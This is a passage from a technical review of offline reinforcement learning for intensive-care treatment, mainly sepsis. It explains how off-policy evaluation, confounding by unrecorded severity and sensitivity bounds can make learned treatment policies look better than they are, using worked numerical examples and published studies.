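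| Policy's step | Value on 1-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Value on 4-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

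Sun and Tang concluded that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall. The evidence for this is weak, because the intervals overlap heavily and almost all of them include the doctors' own result. The four-hour policy had the highest value on one-hour data, but that estimate was based on the equivalent of only 26 patients. The ranking also changed when Sun and Tang used a different model of the doctors' behaviour during training.

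Sun and Tang had to evaluate every policy on binned records, and in simulations by Frost and colleagues, evaluation on binned data failed to detect large differences in performance. The nearly equal values on four-hour data therefore do not show that the step length is harmless. No one has compared step lengths in real patients, so the case against four-hour steps for vasopressors is based mainly on the simulations and on how fast the drugs act.

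### What better processing can and cannot cure

Sun and Crawford split the total bias of an estimate into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\theta_J-\eta}_{\text{total bias}}=\underbrace{(\theta_J-\theta_\infty)}_{\text{from the time windows}}+\underbrace{(\theta_\infty-\eta)}_{\text{what remains}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the true average outcome under a treatment plan, $\theta_J$ is what the method would estimate from unlimited patients with $J$ time steps, and $\theta_\infty$ is what it would estimate with ever finer steps. The difference between $\theta_J$ and $\theta_\infty$ shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. Any difference between $\theta_\infty$ and $\eta$ remains, including any bias from unrecorded causes.

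Misaligned windows are the easiest fault to cure, because the analyst only has to pair the data differently. Recovering the reading that prompted a treatment takes more work, since the windows must end when treatment changes or the algorithm must use the actual times. Frost and colleagues did the latter with a *semi-Markov decision process*, which lets the time between decisions vary. The value of a decision becomes

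$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward collected until the next decision, $\Delta t$ is the time until then, and $V(s')$ is the value of the patient's state at that point. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per ten-minute step, the algorithm multiplies the value of a state two hours away by $0.99^{12}$, or about 0.89. Such methods are still unusual in medicine. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) describes fixed intervals as the dominant approach and work on continuous time as recent.

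Using the actual times helps only if the record contains them. Databases normally record a change in dose, but often don't record a doctor's decision to leave the dose alone after examining the patient. MIMIC-III contains vital signs roughly every hour, so even one-minute windows could not recover a fall in blood pressure that began and ended between two readings. Shorter windows can also cause more laboratory results to appear in the state before the doctor could have seen them, when those results are filed under the time of the blood sample.

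More clusters or richer states can likewise restore information lost in clustering, at the cost of overlap.

Rerunning an analysis with several window lengths is an easy way to check for errors introduced by processing, but it can't show whether doctors acted on something unrecorded. The antibiotic estimates by Adams and colleagues barely changed between one-hour and six-hour windows, but they could have been just as stable and still wrong if doctors had hurried to treat patients who looked worse in ways the records didn't capture.

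## Off-policy evaluation and why it can approve a bad policy

When researchers report that a learned policy would save lives, their estimate nearly always comes from off-policy evaluation. Some of these methods reweight past patients, some predict outcomes by regression, and some do both.

### Reweighting patients

Importance sampling uses the outcomes patients actually had but changes how much each patient counts. A patient's weight is

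$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the learned policy would choose the treatment the patient got at step $t$, and $\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors would choose it. The weight multiplies these ratios over the whole stay. If $R_i$ is the patient's total reward and $N$ the number of patients, ordinary and weighted importance sampling estimate the policy's value as

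$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_iR_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose doctors decide twice for each of three patients whether to give a vasopressor. They are equally likely to give it or withhold it, while the learned policy takes its preferred option 90% of the time. Each decision that matches the policy's preferred option multiplies the patient's importance weight by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

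| Patient | First decision | Second decision | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Match | Match | 3.24 | Survived |
| B | Match | Mismatch | 0.36 | Died |
| C | Mismatch | Mismatch | 0.04 | Survived |

Ordinary importance sampling gives 3.28/3, a survival rate of 109%. The method is correct on average, but a single estimate from few patients can be absurd. The weighted form gives 3.28/3.64, or 90%. It always stays within the range of the observed rewards, though it has some bias in small samples. Nearly all of the 90% comes from patient A, and if A had died, the weighted estimate would have been about 1%.

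The effective sample size measures this dependence on a few patients. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a study of stroke treatment, uses the standard formula:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example it comes to about 1.2 patients out of three. Some researchers instead count every patient whose weight is above zero, which would give three here and can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

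A common refinement weights each reward only by the decisions made before it. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes this per-decision version alongside the usual one. The refinement helps little in sepsis, where the only reward usually comes at the end of the stay, after all the decisions.

### Predicting outcomes

Fitted Q-evaluation works backwards from the outcomes. It begins with a rough guess at the value of every treatment in every state. For each recorded decision, it then adds the reward that followed to the estimated value of letting the learned policy take over from the next state. A regression learns to predict this total from the state and the treatment, and its predictions replace the earlier guess:

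$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{Q}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')\Big)^2$$

Each round carries information about deaths and survivals back one more step. After enough rounds, the policy's value is the average prediction for patients at the start of their stay. The formula closely resembles the Bellman equation used for learning. The main difference is that the Bellman equation assumes the best treatment at the next step, while fitted Q-evaluation assumes the treatment the policy would choose.

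Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) write in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* that AI researchers have come to favour fitted Q-evaluation because it did well in large simulation studies. It is better than trusting the values that a learning algorithm produces for its own policy. In about 450 training runs on stroke data, Rhee found that these values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. But fitted Q-evaluation also returns a value for a treatment that no similar patient received, with no warning sign comparable to a small effective sample size.

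A related method simulates patients under the policy, using transition probabilities estimated from the records. Researchers usually call this model-based evaluation.

Doubly robust estimators start from a prediction and use importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\Big[\hat V(s_i)+w_i\big(R_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat V(s_i)$ is the predicted value of the policy for patient $i$ and $\hat Q(s_i,a_i)$ is the predicted value of the treatment the patient actually got. If the predictions are too optimistic, patients whose care matched the policy will do worse than predicted, and the second term will lower the estimate. With enough data, the result is correct if either the outcome predictions or the doctors' treatment probabilities are correct, hence the name. It still requires sequential ignorability and overlap.

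### How few patients determine the result

Gottesman and colleagues tested these methods on their sepsis patients. They sorted the measurements into 750 states, learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 20%. They repeated this for 50 random splits. Their policy was deterministic (it recommended exactly one treatment in each state), so a patient whose doctors departed from it even once got a weight of zero. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test set had a weight above zero.

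Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a longer stay gives doctors more chances to depart from the policy. If doctors agreed with a policy 70% of the time at each step, their care would match it throughout for 24% of patients who stayed four steps, but for only 1% of those who stayed 13. So an estimate for the whole hospital would depend largely on people who left intensive care, or died, within a day.

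The policy's advice only partly explained why so few patients' treatment matched it. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state, which is as close to the doctors' behavior as a deterministic policy can get. Only 167 of the 3,855 patients received treatment that matched this policy throughout, and their stays averaged six steps.

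The choice of estimator changed the ranking of the policies. The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy, though all the policies had fairly similar medians. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, the learned policy's possible advantage disappeared, and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored best.

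The model-based estimate varied little, but it was far too high. With the discounting Gottesman and colleagues used, the doctors' mortality of 21% corresponds to a value of about 30, and zero mortality to about 50. The model estimated the learned policy's value at around 70, which would require that nobody died and that stays were about half as long. Some of this overestimation carried over to the doubly robust estimator, because it starts from a model's predictions.

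Researchers can keep more patients in an evaluation when the policy allows more than one treatment. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), a paper on policies that offer doctors a set of nearly equivalent treatments, reports that 2,801 of 4,189 test patients remained usable for evaluating such a policy. That count ignores how unequal the patients' weights are. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) reports effective sample sizes of roughly 200 to 380 on the test portion of a sepsis dataset with 14,971 patients. Both figures are improvements on 25, but a few hundred patients is still a small basis for comparing death rates.

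The AI Clinician team avoided weights of zero by assuming that its policy would follow its own advice only 99% of the time. This changes less than it seems to, because a single treatment decision that departs from the advice still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a matching decision would, other things being equal.

### The dispute over the zero-drug policy

In the AI Clinician paper, the policy of never treating also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Jeter and colleagues wrote that this "does not pass the smell test" and suspected a fault in the model or in the evaluation. They noted that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor and were healthier than the rest, which would favour a policy of giving no drugs.

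Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, since weighted importance sampling discards anyone who received a drug. They concluded that it should not be compared with the estimates for the doctors or the AI. They argued that the AI policy's high value had a different source, because that policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that the doctors' treatment was closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI's, yet had the lowest value of the three.

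The reply explains the zero-drug result correctly, but the explanation also describes a failure of the method. Importance sampling should correct for the good health of untreated patients. Doctors rarely leave severely ill patients without drugs, so the few such patients in the data should receive large weights and represent all the others who were equally ill. If the estimate still reflects only healthy people, either the data contained too few severely ill patients without treatment, or the states did not distinguish them from the mildly ill. Either fault could also affect the estimate for the AI policy.

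The AI policy's preference for vasopressors doesn't rule this out. Importance sampling selects patients whose care happened to match a policy, and these patients can be unrepresentative whether the policy recommends many drugs or none. The 25 short-stay patients in the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, matched a learned policy. That policy was not the AI Clinician, but it had the same number of states and the same 25 treatments. According to the reply, there is "no indication" that the AI policy favours the least sick patients. A table of the weights, with the severity and length of stay of the most heavily weighted patients, would have been much better evidence.

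### Estimating what doctors would have done

The weights also depend on $\pi_b$, the doctors' treatment probabilities, which the records do not contain, so researchers have to estimate them. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, for example, estimates them by counting which treatments doctors gave to the 100 most similar patients. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that evaluation depends critically on whether the estimated probabilities match the true ones. Statisticians call a model *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often doctors choose each treatment, so that doctors choose a treatment in 40% of the cases where the model gives it a 40% chance.

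Small errors in the estimated treatment probabilities multiply over a stay. Suppose doctors choose the recommended treatment 40% of the time, but the model estimates 50%. A patient's weight would be about 2.4 times too small after four matching decisions and about 18 times too small after 13. Weighted importance sampling would cancel an error that was the same for everyone, but this one grows with the length of stay, so the analysis would give long-stay patients far too little influence compared with short-stay ones.

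Rhee's stroke study shows that estimated treatment probabilities can be badly wrong even over two decisions. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The learned policy's probabilities can't exceed 1, so the model must have given at least one of the two treatments that patient received a probability of about one in 30 million or less. The effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients.

Epidemiologists routinely check such weights for *covariate balance*. If the weights are right, groups of patients who received different treatments should, after weighting, have similar ages, blood pressures and so on. Spear and colleagues found no studies of learned policies for sepsis or ventilation that had done this check, so they applied it to the usual sepsis data, with 25 treatments and up to 18 steps.

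The groups failed the test because they differed by more than the customary limit. In patients not used to fit the model, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps and less alike after that. Some calculations produced numbers too large for the computer to store. When Spear and colleagues reduced the choice to five levels of fluid, the improvement lasted four steps.

Two common repairs made the balance look restored, largely by making the weights equal. One repair caps large weights. Over a long stay nearly every weight reaches the cap, so patients count equally, as they would without weighting. The other divides each weight by the average for its group. With so many possible treatment sequences, a group may contain a single patient, whose weight then becomes 1. An analyst who saw only the repaired figures could wrongly conclude that the weights had worked.

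### Picking the best of many policies

The AI Clinician was the highest-scoring of 500 candidate policies, and the top score among so many is partly due to luck. If all 500 were equally good and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate would be about 15 points too high on average. The true excess would be smaller for the AI Clinician because its candidates were trained on overlapping groups of patients, which made their errors similar. The team's pessimistic ranking and separate test database also offered some protection.

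Later researchers have kept the selection step. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) describes a replication that evaluates the policy that performs best on the test set out of 500 repeats. Researchers who choose a policy this way need another set of patients to score it, because the test set was already used to choose it.

Researchers can also arrive at a favourable result, even unintentionally, through their choice of evaluation method and reward. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for sequences of treatments, draws on more than 17,000 evaluation runs with public sepsis data. The ranking of the algorithms changed with the evaluation method and how the researchers defined the problem. Under some combinations, policies that chose treatments at random beat the learned ones.

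### Plots of mortality against dose difference

Some researchers also offer simpler evidence for a policy by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The plot is usually U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero, which suggests that patients did best when doctors happened to give the recommended dose. The AI Clinician paper included such plots.

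Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy, for a policy that picked treatments at random, and for one that never treated anyone. All three produced similar U-shaped curves, which were indistinguishable for vasopressors.

For the policy of never treating, the difference between the received and recommended doses is the dose received, and confounding by indication makes mortality rise with that dose. The plots for the other policies look nearly the same because of how researchers usually group the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so on a plot wide enough to show the large ones, three of the four non-zero dose levels are hardly distinguishable from zero. Unless a policy recommends the top level, the difference is therefore almost the same as the dose received.

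Severity can also produce the remaining part of the curve. If a policy recommends the top dose mainly to patients who look very ill, those who receive much less than recommended are very ill, and many of them will die whatever the dose.

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their plots were limited because doses above and below the recommended dose could cancel out over a patient's stay. When they added up the differences without letting them cancel, they got "a different picture".

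### The assumption that learning and evaluation share

More patients, calibrated probabilities and a separate test set would reduce most of the errors described so far. They would do nothing about an unrecorded cause. For a single decision, all the estimators replace the outcome that patients in state $s$ *would* have under treatment $a$ with the average outcome of those who *did* get it:

$$E[Y^{a}\mid s]\;\longrightarrow\;E[Y\mid s,a]$$

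Ignorability makes these two quantities equal, so evaluation can substitute one for the other. The learning algorithm relies on the same substitution, so if an unrecorded cause makes the substitution wrong, the same error affects both learning and evaluation.

In the example of 1,000 patients who look identical in the record, half got a vasopressor, and 90 of the 500 who did not get it died. The learned policy is never to treat.

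- **Importance sampling** gives each untreated patient a weight of 1/0.5, or 2, and so estimates a mortality of 18%.
- **Fitted Q-evaluation** predicts the outcome from the record and the treatment. The record is the same for everyone, so it predicts the average mortality of the untreated patients, 18%.
- **A doubly robust estimator** starts from that 18% and corrects it by the average error of the prediction among untreated patients. That error is zero, because 18% is their actual mortality.

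The true figure is 30%. The methods agree perfectly, and all of them are wrong by 12 percentage points.

The same arithmetic would give the correct answer if the record included severity. Doctors left only 20% of the severely ill untreated, so each of those 100 patients would have a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Each untreated mild patient would have a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. With 50 deaths in the first group and 40 in the second, the estimate would be 5 × 50 + 1.25 × 40 = 300 deaths.

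A balance check would not reveal the problem either. Spear and colleagues present covariate balance partly as a test for hidden confounding, but an analyst can only check balance on variables in the data. In this example, the treated and untreated patients have identical records, so they are perfectly balanced. The check can show that something is wrong with the weights, but it cannot detect a confounder missing from the record.

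Recent studies often report several estimators side by side. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) presents four, including model-based evaluation and fitted Q-evaluation, to "triangulate policy value". Agreement among them is evidence against errors that affect only some of the methods, such as unstable weights or a poor regression, but not against an unrecorded cause, which affects them all. Some estimators also share more than the assumption that there is no such cause. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, for instance, the doubly robust and fitted Q-evaluation estimates use the same restricted version of each policy.

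The shared error does more harm than random noise because the learning algorithm selects treatments that appear to work. Suppose a drug has no effect in any state, and true mortality is 20% everywhere. Doctors treat half the patients in each state. In half of the states, they give the drug mostly to patients whose prognosis is better for reasons the records don't show, so mortality appears to be 17.5% with the drug and 22.5% without it. In the other states, they do the opposite and the figures are reversed. The learned policy gives the drug in the first group of states and withholds it in the second. Its estimated mortality is 17.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points lower than the doctors', but the true gain is zero. Picking the best of many noisy estimates also produces false gains, but testing on new patients would remove those and not this one, as long as the doctors behaved the same way.

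Comparing a model's doses with the doctors' can still lead to approving a bad policy. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao kept the version of each model that best predicted doctors' doses in patients held back from training. A model scores better on this measure when it copies the dose reductions that accompany the withdrawal of care.

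The size of the shared error in real sepsis data is unknown. Bruns-Smith and Zhou consider the assumption of no hidden confounding "likely violated" in the MIMIC-III sepsis data, since doctors probably used information that the database lacks. Even a small bias could matter, because researchers often report mortality reductions of only a few percentage points.

### What a second hospital can show

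Testing a policy on records from another hospital can show that the policy fitted quirks of the first dataset or that its score was due to luck. How well the test can expose an unrecorded cause depends on how doctors at the second hospital make their decisions.

Suppose four hospitals each have 500 severely ill and 500 mildly ill patients, with the same death rates as in the original example. Severity is missing from every record. The hospitals differ only in how strongly their doctors prefer to treat the severely ill.

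| Severe patients treated | Mild patients treated | Mortality under current care | Estimated mortality if nobody is treated | True mortality if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 25.8% | 18% | 30% |
| 70% | 30% | 26.2% | 22% | 30% |
| 55% | 45% | 26.8% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 27.0% | 30% | 30% |

A policy learned in the first hospital and tested in the second would still appear to save 4.2 lives per 100 patients, when it would actually cause 3.8 additional deaths. Data from the third hospital would count against the policy, because doctors there rely on severity so little that the bias no longer hides the drug's benefit. In the fourth, doctors in effect treat at random, so the estimate is correct.

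External validation is therefore most informative when doctors at the new hospitals use the missing information differently from those in the training data. Hospitals whose doctors have similar training and follow the same guidelines provide a weak test. The AI Clinician team pooled 128 American hospitals into a single estimate in its external test, so readers can't tell from it whether the policy's advantage shrinks where doctors rely less on their impressions of severity.

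Jeter and colleagues criticised that external test on other grounds. They calculated from the published patient numbers that 83.5% of the patients would have had sepsis, and blamed this implausibly high figure on the exclusion criteria. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the calculation had left out more than 900,000 patients without antibiotics or without samples sent for microbiology. Including them gives a much more plausible figure of about 10.4%. They also explained that the external data covered only patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours of admission to intensive care, because setting a separate time window for each patient would have taken too much computing.

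Jeter and colleagues also doubted the data's quality. The reply conceded that the database was messy, with over 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. It defended excluding hospitals with incomplete dose records, reasonably arguing that a hospital's lack of computing staff to connect a system hardly biases a study of how patients respond to fluids. Neither side discussed whether doctors in both databases had acted on the same unrecorded signs, which matters more for deciding whether the second test was independent of the first.

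### Apparent gains in a stroke registry

Rhee's study shows that severity can mislead evaluation even when the record contains it. Rhee used a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions and based the main analysis on 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. Soon after the stroke and again at discharge, the policies chose among six combinations of drugs, most of them meant to prevent further clots. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

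Rhee first compared five families of algorithms using a common reward. None showed a convincing improvement over the doctors. Rhee then varied the reward for one of them, conservative Q-learning. The whole study included 14 reward designs. With a standard reward, the policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors under fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early worsening raised this gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167, so even the larger gain is only about 6% of a point, but many researchers would have reported it as a success.

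To check whether severity explained the gain, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, which accounted for about 70% of the variation. Rhee then based the reward on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, so that having a mild stroke no longer earned a high reward by itself. The gain fell to 0.0033. It was 0.0025 after the penalty for early worsening was adjusted in the same way, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

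Those comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the adjustment, because the adjusted reward also dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for very good recovery. Outcomes at one year, available for 35,744 patients, provide a better test, because the two final rewards differed only in whether Rhee subtracted the average disability of all patients or the disability predicted for each one. The gain was 0.0133 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.020) with the average and −0.0004 (−0.005 to 0.004) with the individual predictions.

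Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding" and attributes it to the reward. But in principle, the adjustment should not have changed the difference between the learned policy's value and the doctors' value. A patient's expected disability at admission is the same whichever policy follows, so subtracting it lowers both values by the same amount. The gain could disappear only if the calculation had not already fully adjusted for severity. The regression in fitted Q-evaluation had severity among its inputs, but its estimate of the policy's value apparently still included some of the benefit of patients having arrived in better condition.

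The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to about 27% in Rhee's estimate, but that is too little to explain the change. A near-zero result is also plausible for these patients because doctors in the registry already followed the guidelines closely. Rhee could make the adjustment only because the registry includes a severity score for each patient on arrival. Researchers using sepsis records can't adjust for a doctor's impression of a patient if nobody wrote it down.

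## Bounding or removing the bias of unrecorded causes

Records can't show how much an unrecorded cause has distorted an estimate of a policy's value. If researchers assume that the cause had only a limited influence on doctors' treatment decisions, they can calculate how large the distortion could be, which gives a range of possible values for the policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such methods show "how quickly a policy recommendation changes as hidden bias grows". Other methods try to recover the policy's true value by using extra variables that carry information about the hidden cause or that affect treatment for reasons unrelated to it.

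### The marginal sensitivity model

The most common way to limit the hidden cause is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. It concerns two probabilities that a patient gets treatment $a$. One, $\pi_b(a\mid s)$, depends only on the recorded state, so an analyst can estimate it. The other, $\pi_b(a\mid s,u)$, also depends on the hidden cause $u$, so nobody can. The model converts both to odds and assumes that they differ by at most a factor Γ:

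$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

If Γ is 1, the hidden cause has no influence on treatment. If Γ is 2, a patient whose chance of treatment is estimated from the records at 50% could have a true chance anywhere from one third to two thirds.

In the example of 1,000 patients who look identical in the record, doctors gave the drug to half the patients overall, including 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill. The odds of treatment based on the record are 1, but the true odds are 4 for the severely ill and 1/4 for the mildly ill, so the true Γ is 4. An analyst wouldn't know this and would have to try several values of Γ.

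The learned policy in that example never treats, and importance sampling estimates its mortality at 18%, because 90 of the 500 untreated patients died. Each untreated patient has a weight of 2, but under the sensitivity model the correct weight could be anything from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ. In the worst case, the 90 patients who died have the largest weight and the 410 survivors have the smallest. The largest weight is exactly Γ times the smallest, so after normalising (dividing by the total weight) the worst case is

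$$\text{mortality}=\frac{90\,\Gamma}{90\,\Gamma+410}$$

The best case reverses the weights.

| Γ | Lowest possible mortality | Highest possible mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 1.2 | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| 1.58 | 12.2% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 30.5% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 46.8% |

Mortality under current care is 25.8%, so the policy's apparent advantage is no longer certain once Γ passes about 1.58. Γ would reach that value if doctors treated 61% of severely ill patients and 39% of mildly ill patients. The intervals would be just as wide with a hundred times as many patients.

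These intervals are wider than they need to be. At Γ = 4 the lower end is 5.2%, but mortality without the drug can't be below 9%, because 90 of the 1,000 patients are known to have died untreated. The lower end is too low because the weights in the best case add up to about 2,160 patients instead of 1,000. A *sharp* bound is the narrowest that the assumptions allow, and here it requires the weights to add up to exactly 1,000 patients. Each untreated patient then represents themselves and between 1/Γ and Γ treated patients. At Γ = 4, the 90 patients who died could represent up to 360 of the treated, for a total of 450 deaths, or as few as 22.5, for a total of 112.5. The interval narrows to between 11.25% and 45%.

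With the sharp bound, the policy still does better than current care until Γ reaches 1.87. The untreated half of the patients fare the same under both, so the comparison depends only on the treated half. With the drug, 33.6% of them died. Without it, their mortality could be at most Γ times the 18% seen in the untreated, which equals 33.6% when Γ is about 1.87.

An analyst could also assume nothing about the doctors. Without the drug, the treated patients might then all have survived or all have died, so mortality under the policy could be anywhere from 9% to 59%. Such an interval always includes the mortality under current care, so it can never show that a new policy is better.

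### Learning a policy for the worst case

Much of this work in machine learning goes back to *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018), which used the sensitivity model to choose a policy as well as to check one. For each candidate policy, the method finds the weights that make it look worst compared with a baseline such as current care, then picks the candidate whose worst case is least bad. Since keeping the baseline always gives a difference of zero, the method departs from it only if the data support a change at the chosen Γ.

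Kallus and Zhou tested their robust method on hormone replacement therapy, where a large observational study and a randomised trial had run in parallel. In the observational study, women on hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the investigators stopped the hormone arm early because heart disease had risen dangerously. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on partly simulated data from the observational study and evaluated them on the trial data. Policies learned by ordinary methods did harm, while the robust method could improve on the baseline.

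In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), Hess, Frauen and colleagues replaced the numerical search for the worst case with an explicit formula for the sharp bound. They also derived an estimator of the bound with the lowest possible variance. In simulations with a true Γ of 6, their policy improved the outcome by 0.89 compared with random treatment, against 0.40 for the 2018 method and 0.18 for an ordinary doubly robust method. At a true Γ of 2, however, the ordinary method did better than theirs (1.30 against 1.12), so a cautious method can produce a worse policy when confounding is weak.

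Hess and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create confounding, they removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method found the best policy of those compared when Γ was set to 24, although removing patients this way changes the odds of any treatment by a factor of about four at most. The setting that gives the best policy therefore does not reliably indicate how strong the confounding was, and researchers using ordinary hospital records have no trial data for finding out which setting works best.

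The method covers a single decision among a fixed set of treatments. Continuous doses require a different model because the odds of getting one exact dose have no meaning. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) develops bounds for that case.

### How the bounds grow over a stay

A patient's importance weight is a product over every decision, so the uncertainty about it multiplies too. If doctors are equally likely to follow or depart from the policy at each step, the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weights is Γ after one decision and $\Gamma^T$ after $T$ decisions. A Γ of 1.2 moves a 50% chance of treatment only to between 45% and 55%, but over the 18 steps of the AI Clinician's 72 hours, the ratio grows to $1.2^{18}$, or about 27. If 18% of the patients whose care matched a policy had died, the policy's true mortality could then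 be anywhere from under 1% to 85%. Keeping the ratio below 1.58 would require a Γ below about 1.026 at each step.

The ratio grows more slowly if the policy recommends what doctors usually do. With a Γ of 1.2, the ratio after 18 steps is 1.9 for a treatment that doctors choose 90% of the time and about 370 for one they choose 10% of the time. This matters for the AI Clinician, because doctors had rarely chosen its recommended treatment in nearly a third of its states.

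Researchers have looked for assumptions that keep the bounds useful. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) assumed that past treatments don't influence the hidden causes. They argued that without some such restriction, an analyst might have to be "exponentially conservative". Their method finds sharp bounds on a policy's long-run average reward, and they demonstrated it on a small artificial grid. A long-run average doesn't describe a stay in intensive care well, because the stay lasts days and ends in discharge or death.

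### Confounding at a single decision

Namkoong and colleagues showed that confounding at every step can make the bias grow exponentially. They also developed a bound for the case where only one decision is confounded, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. The analyst knows how treated patients fared and needs a worst case for how untreated patients would have fared with the drug. The method fits a regression that weights patients who did worse than predicted Γ times as heavily as those who did better, which lowers the prediction. It needs one regression for each possible treatment at that decision, rather than one for every sequence of treatments that could follow.

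Namkoong and colleagues tested the bound in a sepsis simulator with at most five decisions. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and were otherwise optimal. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics more often to patients who were going to do well, which made antibiotics look better than they were. In the test with the strongest confounding, doctors gave antibiotics to about 69% of the patients with a good outlook and 31% of the others. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds between these two groups, which gives a Γ of 5. In Tan's model, Γ is about 2.2.

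Antibiotics were better in the simulator, and the new bounds supported that conclusion up to a Γ of 5.6 on their scale, just above the true value. A naive bound, which multiplies the contribution of bad outcomes by Γ and divides that of good ones by Γ, stopped supporting it at 1.75. Both bounds are valid, so the conclusion looked fragile under the naive bound mostly because that bound is loose.

A second simulation covered speech therapy for children with autism, with hidden confounding at the second of two decisions. Ordinary evaluation rated adding a speech device for slow responders above using the device from the start, even in a version where it was the worse policy. With Γ set to its true value of 2, the bounds showed that hidden confounding could explain the whole apparent advantage. In another version, where adding the device for slow responders was the better policy, the conclusion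 held for Γ up to 4.2.

A bound for fluids and vasopressors would have to cover more than one confounded decision. Namkoong and colleagues considered extending the method to between two and five, but the calculation then loses the mathematical property that makes it tractable. They also found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps, because too few patients received care that resembled the policy.

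### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every decision but assume that the hidden causes are memoryless. They adapted fitted Q-iteration, which resembles fitted Q-evaluation but picks the best treatment at each step. Their version replaces the average future outcome with a pessimistic one:

$$\bar Q(s,a)=\alpha\times(\text{average outcome})+(1-\alpha)\times(\text{average of the worst outcomes})$$

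Here $\alpha=\pi_b(a\mid s)+\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)/\Gamma$, and the "worst outcomes" are the lowest $1/(1+\Gamma)$ of them. For the 1,000 patients with Γ = 4, $\alpha$ is 0.625, and the worst fifth of the untreated is 100 patients, including all 90 who died. The worst-case mortality is 0.625 × 18% + 0.375 × 90% = 45%, the same as the sharp bound. With more than two treatments, the result is still a valid bound but may be wider than necessary.

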